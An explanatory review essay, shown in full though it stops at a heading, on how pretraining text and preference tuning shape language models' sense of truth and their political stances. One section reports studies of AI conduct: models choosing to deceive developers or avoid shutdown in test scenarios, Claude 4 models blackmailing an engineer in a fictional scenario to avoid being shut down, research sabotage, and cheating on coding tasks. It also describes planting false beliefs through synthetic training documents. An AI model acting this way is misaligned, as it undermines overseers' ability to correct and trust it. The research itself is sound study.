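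The models did not favor the correct answer at any size when the false solutions all followed one consistent rule. The figures are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to assign more probability to shorter strings. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The contrast between random errors and a consistent false rule also held in larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on problems they had not seen in training. Their correct share was 54.5–56.8% with random errors and 49.3–50.7% with a consistent rule.

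Models favored whichever of the two consistent systems appeared more often in the training data. A model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Random errors were less damaging. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer still received 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would receive if the model copied the frequencies.

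Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that these experiments demonstrate compression as the mechanism. The main evidence in an earlier version came from replacing one false rule with two and choosing between them at random for each problem. Pairwise wins for the correct answer rose from 47% to 79%, apparently because the errors had become harder to compress. But the correct share stayed at 48%, so the same probability was only being split between two wrong answers instead of one. Another test used a single false rule that required between 1 and 64 stored numbers. If compression were responsible, the correct share should have risen with the length of the rule, but at 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

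Whether the model could predict which error would appear mattered more. When one digit of the problem determined the error in a way the larger models could learn, the correct share fell to 43–45%. The correct answer was still about twice as probable as the wrong answer in the text, so the drop may reflect lower confidence rather than a shift towards the error.

An exception to the main result came from the test of rule length, where the simplest false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the other steps correct. Models of every size favoured the correct answer over this rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. So models can favour the correct answer even when a false rule is consistent, and it isn't yet clear which properties of the rule decide this.

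### Do models represent truth internally?

All of this concerns which answers a model finds probable. A separate line of research looks for truth inside the model. At each layer, a model represents a statement as a list of numbers, h, with 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers take statements they know to be true or false and fit a linear probe, which is a list of weights, w, that turns h into a probability:

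P(statement is true) = σ(w · h)

The probe's weights define a "truth direction" in the model's activations. The further along it a statement lies, the higher the probability the probe assigns to its being true. A probe trained on statements about cities often works on other topics too, which led some researchers to argue that models have a general representation of truth.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain how next-token prediction could produce such a direction. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, a model can predict a passage better by tracking whether the text so far is accurate. They trained a tiny model on pairs of claims that were either both correct or both random. Identifying which kind of pair it is reduces the model's loss on the second claim by up to one bit when half the pairs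 are correct, and by about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the model developed a direction that separated true from false, though only long after it had memorized the facts.

Llama 3 8B behaved as this explanation predicts. The correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations along the truth direction tended to make the correct ending more probable again. In the toy model, though, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with its subject, so a direction learned this way would track the most common answer, whether or not it was right.

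Critics have found that truth directions change when they shouldn't. In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that this failure depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that it also depends on the layer. In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements got almost every negated one backwards, which suggests that it was partly detecting the word "not". In the middle layers, probes classified both kinds well. But the directions were reliable mainly for simple recall and failed when the model had to count or do arithmetic in several steps.

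Context is a harder problem for probes. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues found that probes responded to relevant information in the preceding text, as they should, but often also to irrelevant text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 a scripted conversation in which an AI comes to say that it is conscious. At the start, the model represented "no" as the factual answer to questions such as whether it has subjective experiences. By the end, it represented "yes" as factual, while its representations of basic science facts had barely changed. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

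In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these findings by arguing that models have both general truth directions and narrower ones for particular kinds of statement. Probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and widely accepted moral judgements, but performed near chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all these kinds together did well on each, so a general direction exists. Shifting the model along that direction slightly worsened its answers, though, while shifting it along the narrower ones improved them.

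Researchers now disagree more about how far truth directions can be trusted than about whether they exist. For simple, uncontested facts, a probe on a suitable layer separates true statements from false ones very well. Nobody has shown that a probe can do this for contested claims, and Lampinen's results suggest that a conversation can change what a model represents as factual on the very topic being discussed. Output probabilities are a weaker guide to truth, even for plain facts. In *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the method that did best in English ranked a true statement above a false one 78% of the time in that language, but only about 60% of the time in Hindi and Thai.

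### When a false account is widespread and consistent

Political disputes lack most of the clues that help models recognize ordinary errors. Think tanks on opposing sides both publish formal, well-edited reports, so style does little to distinguish them. If a model relies on agreement with the rest of its training text, the side that publishes more has an advantage, which is one reason to examine how much of that text comes from state-controlled media. A model can also learn each side as a separate group of writers and write like whichever group the prompt resembles.

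A partisan account is also more like Krestnikov's consistent rule than a random error, because its supporters repeat the same claims and the claims support one another. Krestnikov found the same pattern in ordinary prose after replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs did not favour the originals. But nobody has yet run this kind of experiment on real rival accounts of the world.

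Consistent documents can even override what a model has already learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model trained on the cake claim used the false temperature when writing code for an oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Models trained this way usually kept to the false claim when another model argued against it, and their internal representations of it often resembled those of real knowledge.

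The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Training on a false claim is therefore probably less effective when the claim conflicts with many other things the model has learned. By contrast, conflicting claims about how immigration affects wages are each compatible with nearly everything else a model has learned about economics. Opposing value judgements need not conflict with any facts.

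## Does a model have political and moral leanings before preference tuning?

Base models lean towards one side on many contested questions, but only weakly. A base model can continue a speech for either side of a debate, so its leaning shows only when a prompt favours neither. The most obvious explanation for the leaning is the balance of opinion in the training text. To test this, researchers need a way to measure the stances of a model that doesn't reliably answer questions. They also need to know what text it learned from, or to change that text and see whether the model's stances change.

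### Base models are hard to question

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) tested several models on 1,222 yes-or-no political questions. The base version of OLMo answered "no" to every one. The base version of Llama 70B did better, but its probability of answering "yes" varied little between questions, averaging 55% with a standard deviation of 9 points. The instruction-tuned version averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 41 points, because its probability of answering "yes" was close to 100% on some questions and close to 0% on others.

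A model that always answers "no" can appear to hold a political position. OLMo would seem conservative if the test listed proposals to raise public spending, and progressive if it listed proposals to cut spending. Careful tests therefore pair each proposal with its opposite, so that a tendency to answer "no" cancels out.

### Political text in open training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, counted political documents in the training data of three open models: OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. They chose these models because their training data is public, mostly in English, and does not overlap. They drew about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics collections. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with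 "neutral" covering both non-political text, such as recipes, and centrist editorials.

| Training data | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
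| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contains less politics but is more one-sided.

The two sides also write about partly different topics. Both cover the federal government, climate and China. Left-leaning documents more often deal with minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. So a model may learn about a given topic mostly from the side that writes about it more.

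To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues measured stances on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state, restricting migration, and law and order. For the data, another language model marked which documents support or oppose each policy, and the stance is

stance of the data = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

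The models responded to 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One statement is that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for an expanded welfare state. Each statement appeared in six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, with twelve different instructions. Each model answered every combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model took the same side almost every time, and a score near 0 means that it took each side about equally often.

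The models' answers mostly supported left-leaning policies and opposed right-leaning ones, and so did the text in their training data. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's stances and those in its data averaged 0.88 over seven model-dataset pairs. For the base version of OLMo 3, it was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the dataset, and it rose only to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues infer that a model's stances already match those in its data after pretraining.

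### How much the correlation can prove

The count of left- and right-leaning documents is fairly reliable. On a hand-labelled sample of training documents, the classifier found 81% of the left-leaning texts and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Correcting for this difference alone would raise the left-to-right ratio in Dolma 3 from 1.77 to about 1.9. On American news articles, the classifier found only 59% and 75%, which would put the ratio at about 2.25. Ceron and colleagues also did a rougher check without a classifier, sorting news pages by the known leaning of the outlet, and found a leftward tilt in the three datasets they could check.

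False alarms are a bigger worry, because neutral documents are much more common than political ones. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as political, those errors would make up about a sixth of all the documents it labelled political. It mislabelled 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, since only 6% of Dolma 3 got a political label, but nobody has measured it there.

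The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on eight points for each pair, and those points fall into two groups: four left-leaning policies that the models support and three right-leaning ones that they oppose, with law and order near zero. Two such groups produce a high correlation almost automatically. In an invented example, suppose the data's stances are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on the first four issues, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 on the next three, and 0 on law and order. A model that scored 0.3 on each of the first four, −0.3 on each of the next three and 0 on the last would have a correlation of 0.94 with the data, even though it reproduced none of the differences within either group.

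The seven pairs are not independent tests either, because five of them involve versions of OLMo 3. The four pretraining datasets also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's stances would probably match another model's training data about as well as its own. The results are consistent with models picking up the general slant of English text online, but they can't show that choosing different web pages would give a model different stances.

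Pythia's stances did not clearly match its pretraining data. It learned from the most left-leaning of the four datasets, yet it had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues and slightly favoured restricting migration. The correlation between its stances and its data was 0.66, which is not significant with eight data points. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, so the poor match may come from a problem with the test rather than with the theory. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as associative, not causal, and leave changing the data and retraining the models to future work.

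### Why earlier studies placed base models further right

Santurkar and colleagues' *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on questions from US opinion surveys. The base models gave answers further to the right than the models tuned with human feedback did. According to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), this and several other studies, mostly about American politics, found that instruction tuning makes models more left-leaning.

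A base model can be further right than its tuned version and still lean left. On a scale from −1 (always right) to 1 (always left), the base model could score 0.1 and the tuned version 0.4. OLMo 3 fits this pattern, since all its versions lean in the same direction and differ mainly in how strongly. Its fine-tuning examples are also much more one-sided than its pretraining text.

The two studies also measure political leaning differently. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with groups of American survey respondents, while Ceron and colleagues scored models on their agreement with policies that European parties argue about, with zero as the midpoint. A model that supports free childcare slightly more often than it opposes it leans left on the European scale but could still be near the middle of American opinion.

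Unreliable answers probably also make base models look more moderate. If a model's answers depend only partly on the question, they will be mixed, and their average will look moderate. If tuning only taught the model to answer consistently, its measured leaning would grow without any change in its politics. Tuning can also shrink the measured leaning by making a model decline to take sides. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of a Gemma model to 22.1% in the tuned one, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. A comparison between base and tuned models therefore depends partly on whether researchers count neutral answers or drop them.

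None of this proves that the older base models leaned left. They were different models, and outsiders can't repeat Ceron's count on their training text because OpenAI has not published it.

### State-controlled media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies to trace how slanted text from government-controlled media gets from web pages into chatbot answers. Five of the studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes articles that newspapers then print, often as their own.

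The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. It checked 189 million Chinese-language documents for long sequences of words shared with about 531,000 scripted newspaper articles and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. Of those documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

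Companies don't publish what their commercial models train on, so the second study tested whether those models had memorized the material. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words and checked whether they produced something close to the rest. GPT and Claude models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were therefore almost certainly trained on such text, but the test didn't measure how it affected their answers.

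The third study tested the effect directly. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, with the state-coordinated ones removed

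Researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents of extra pretraining and gave each copy the same short fine-tuning on English instructions. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had the same fine-tuning but no extra pretraining. After 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the other model's almost 80% of the time.

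All three kinds of text made the model more favourable, so part of the shift comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. But the scripted articles had the largest effect, even compared with ordinary state-controlled news about the same events. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered no and described China as a democratic country. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

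The 80% figure is a pairwise win rate, so it measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not by how much. The experiment exaggerates what would happen in a real training run in at least one respect, because the model was trained on the articles last and models tend to retain recent text better. The researchers updated only a small set of added parameters. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they say they don't know how closely their setup resembles commercial training.

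If commercial models learned from the same material, they should answer more favourably about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing the original languages. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not more positive in Chinese about everything. With a language model as the judge, the figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, all versions from 2024 or earlier. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

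The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. A country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in such a language. In countries with less press freedom, as measured by the World Press Freedom Index, the models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more pro-government. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages.

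### Which of these steps are causal

Only the third study changes a model's training text and observes the result, so it alone shows that state-scripted text causes a more favourable slant, and it shows this for small open models. The first two studies establish that such text is present in training data. The fourth and fifth are also experiments, but they vary the language of the question. They show that asking in Chinese causes a more favourable answer, but they don't show why. Chinese text written without state involvement may also be more positive about China than English text is. The 37-country comparison is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, possibly including how much text in their languages is online.

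The commercial models had also all been through post-training before anyone tested them. If the developers' tuning examples were mostly in English, or if their Chinese-speaking annotators had different views from their English-speaking ones, tuning could have created or widened the gap between languages. The third study makes pretraining a plausible source, because its models differed only in the text they were trained on before identical fine-tuning. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each piece of evidence has other possible explanations, but argue that media control explains all six results best. That seems right for China, but for the other countries the evidence is only a pattern in chatbot answers, with no search of the training text and no training experiment.

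The influence they describe can occur without any intent to manipulate AI. State media publish in bulk, repeat the same phrases and rarely charge for access, while many independent newspapers put their articles behind a paywall or sue AI companies for using them. State media's plentiful, repetitive text is much like the consistent false rule in Krestnikov's experiments, which models learned as readily as the true one and preferred when it was more common.

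### Different base models, different reward models

Leanings from pretraining can also enter through the reward model. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained both a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

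To check whether this pattern held more broadly, the researchers used word lists that psychologists have validated for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "capability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "family". Across 27 variants of the question, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the models treat these words as good and not just as likely. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama models.

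A second word list, for moral concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, gave a less clear result. Gemma reward models ranked words about care higher as answers to the positive questions and lower as answers to the negative ones. But they ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both kinds of question, so the difference for those words may not reflect approval.

The researchers then found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models give to these words, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. They also used the relation behind DPO to work out what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model through preference tuning. This implied reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes, after they adjusted the scores to ignore very unlikely words. The gap generally grew with model size.

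The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained themselves from either Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings. The same difference appeared. It was widest at the start of training, narrowed quickly, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Larger sets of preference data narrowed it further. Only the starting model varied, so it must have caused the difference. The starting models were instruction-tuned versions, so their developers' own tuning could have contributed, but the pretrained versions already leaned the same way.

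These are one-word answers about abstract ideals, and preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is not a position on taxes or abortion. The result matters more for understanding how a leaning from pretraining can persist through preference tuning. When developers build the reward model from the same family as the model they are tuning, both models can carry the leaning. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves the leaning directly, while a weak penalty gives more influence to the reward model, which may share it.

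### Text about AI and the conduct of AI

Waight and colleagues considered it too expensive to train many models from scratch on different mixes of text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Alignment Pretraining*, though their subject was how AI systems behave. The web contains much fiction about hostile machines and many technical discussions of how AI might deceive its developers. A model that learns from such text how an AI behaves might behave that way when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant.

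The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text without documents about AI, which their filter found in about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus roughly 1% generated documents, such as news stories, lecture transcripts and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

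Each of the test's 4,174 scenarios had two possible actions, one aligned with the developers' intentions and one misaligned, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The generated documents described situations like those in the scenarios taken from articles about AI safety, but none matched the scenarios taken from a textbook.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
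|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents with misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents with aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the first and third rows probably reflect little preference either way and are not evidence of a hostile AI. The clear effect is in the last row, where good examples made the model choose well even in situations that no generated document had covered. Bad examples made no difference in those situations. Removing the documents about AI helped less than adding good examples, perhaps because a model that has read almost nothing about AI in such situations has little to base its choice on.

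The differences shrank after SFT and DPO but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one that had read good examples did so 9% of the time. Unexpectedly, the model that had read bad examples ended up better than the one that had read ordinary text, possibly because training can more easily remove bad behaviour that a model represents clearly. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout.

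These results come from small models answering two-choice questions, with a single training run for each condition. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested some of the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents showing well-behaved AI, another on the same number showing badly behaved AI, and a third on neither set, then gave all three the same training in reasoning. On Tice's questions, the three copies scored in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in Tice's results. In most tests based on conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

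Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had more success with the company's own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had covered conversations but hardly any situations where the model uses software tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

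The different results may depend on what the later training covers. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions. In every example the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show whether to prioritize fairness or low cost. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers and then fine-tuned on the same examples chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

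What a model reads in pretraining can therefore decide how it behaves when later training examples fit more than one motive. But this effect was easy to override. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

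## How does each stage of post-training change the stances a model takes?

Post-training can change how often a model takes a side, which side it takes and how one-sided its answers are. In experiments on small open models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets most stances early, because its example answers take clear stances, while the two answers in an ordinary preference pair usually don't differ in stance. When they do differ, preference tuning can change a model's stances a lot, and it tends to exaggerate the view most annotators hold.

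### Two calculations

Ideally, preference tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Suppose a model supports immigration in 60% of its answers, stays neutral in 30% and opposes it in 10%. Annotators like neutral answers, so the reward model scores those 1 and all others 0. With β = 0.5, the multiplier for neutral answers is exp(2), or about 7.39.

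| Answer | Before tuning | Multiplier | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.60 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 7.39 | 0.76 |
| Oppose | 0.10 | 1 | 0.03 |

The model is now neutral three times out of four, but supporting answers are still six times as common as opposing ones. Rewarding balance in each answer doesn't make the two sides equally likely. For that, the reward model would have to score opposing answers about 0.9 points (β × ln 6) above supporting ones.

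Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model learns this perfectly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B's. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, tuning changes the odds of A over B from even to (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, that is nearly 4,800 to 1.

| Annotators who prefer A | Probability of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
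|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". They prove that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences exactly, so better preference data would not prevent it. Setting β = 1 does not guarantee that the tuned model will match annotators' preferences either, because its answers also depend on the starting model's leaning. If the starting model gives B 80% of the time, tuning at β = 1 raises A only to 37%, although 70% of annotators prefer A.

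Their remedy replaces the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for varied answers. The ideal solution then gives A exactly 70% of the time, whatever the starting model did. In practice they had to restrict the bonus to answers that resemble natural language. A measure of the distance between the tuned model's answers and the reward model's preferences fell by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for a smaller model.

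Sharpening is useful when annotators disagree about a fact. If 70% of them recognize the correct date of a treaty, the model should give that date every time. But the objective also pushes the model toward giving the majority answer every time when 70% of annotators agree on a moral question.

### SFT copies the stances in its examples

Bhatia and colleagues measured how models' stances change during training. They took four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) and put their 550 value questions to copies saved along the way. They trained each model with SFT on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with the chatbot GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains about 50,000 instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, most of them for everyday tasks.

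The choice of dataset made a large difference. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and this probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and its probability of a supporting answer by 0.15.

The datasets' own stances explain most of this. GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the WildChat examples related to the test questions as neutral, and 67% of the related Alpaca examples as supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the neutrality the models learned therefore probably came from GPT-3.5's refusals. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political positions.

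Alpaca's supportive tilt isn't necessarily left-wing, because "support" means being in favour of whatever the topic is, and the topics include the death penalty and religious belief as well as abortion and LGBTQ+ rights. Bhatia and colleagues note that synthetic training data is often skewed towards agreeable answers, which could produce the same pattern without any political bias.

These results may still be compatible with those of Ceron and colleagues, who found that OLMo 3's stances already matched its training data before SFT. Ceron's team asked models to agree or disagree with policy statements, which measures the side a model favours. The largest change in the WildChat runs was in how often the model took a side at all, as in the first calculation. SFT can change that a great deal without changing which side is more common among the answers that take one. Bhatia and colleagues studied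 only post-training, so their experiments don't show how much of the final leaning came from pretraining.

Some other biases hardly change during SFT. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 saved copies of models, including OLMo 2 from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training. They compared the probabilities of paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the preference for stereotyped sentences grew most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly level through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference was stronger for pairs in which the stereotyped words occur together more often in the pretraining text.

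This test measures the probability the model assigns to a sentence, not how it answers questions. SFT trains the model on how an assistant should reply, so a tuned model could give a stereotype a high probability and still decline to endorse it when asked.

### Why ordinary preference data changed little

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues tuned their models with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO, a variant of DPO, trains the model until the chosen answer is more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin, after adjusting for length. Unlike DPO, it doesn't compare the model with the starting model. They used two standard datasets of about 61,000 pairs each: UltraFeedback, which contains ratings of answers on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and HH-RLHF, which contains judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

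They conclude that preference tuning on this data barely changed the models' stances, but their figures for UltraFeedback differ by topic. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13. On climate change, PPO raised support for action by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, mostly by reducing neutral answers. Those shifts are larger than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca produced for immigration, but smaller than the 0.38 from WildChat.

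The preference pairs give good reason to expect small shifts in stance. Bhatia and colleagues estimated the stances of the chosen and rejected answers and found them nearly identical in most pairs. The answers differed in length, tone or style. When an annotator picks the better written of two answers that favour immigration, the choice provides no information about whether the model should favour immigration.

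A dataset like this can still move stances indirectly. For example, if annotators prefer confident answers, and confident answers on climate change usually support action, then rewarding confidence would also increase support for action. Nobody has tested whether this explains the shift on climate change.

### When the two answers differ in values

To find out whether the data or the methods had limited the change, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with strongly contrasting values. They took 9,453 prompts from the two datasets and had Qwen2.5 72B write one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They always labeled the supporting answer as chosen in one version of the data and reversed the labels in the other. The table gives the change in the probability of the chosen stance for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

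| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO can therefore overturn the stances SFT established. On abortion, it turned a mostly neutral model into one that almost always took the chosen side, whichever side that was. Bhatia and colleagues describe DPO as strengthening stances the model already leans towards and only partly shifting the others. This description fits immigration better than abortion or climate change, where the shift towards opposition was larger than the shift towards support.

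The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts, but the penalty can't be the whole explanation. PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution, and the penalty's weight, β, was 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, so in theory PPO should have moved further. But PPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was only a twentieth of DPO's. PPO also learns only from answers the model itself writes, so a model that almost never opposes immigration gives the reward model few opposing answers to score. For DPO, the researchers report that a larger β allowed larger shifts, the reverse of what the objective implies. These results suggest that the runs ended well short of the ideal solution.

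PPO also behaved very differently after SFT on Alpaca. When the chosen answers opposed the topic, it raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration, 0.42 on climate action and 0.54 on progressive economic policy, in each case more than DPO did. The appendix lists identical shifts for Llama and Qwen in this setting, probably because of a copying error, so these figures are best treated as evidence about one model. Even so, they contradict the general conclusion that PPO preserves the stances SFT taught, and they show that a method's effect depends on the model it starts from.

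### How a majority view grows

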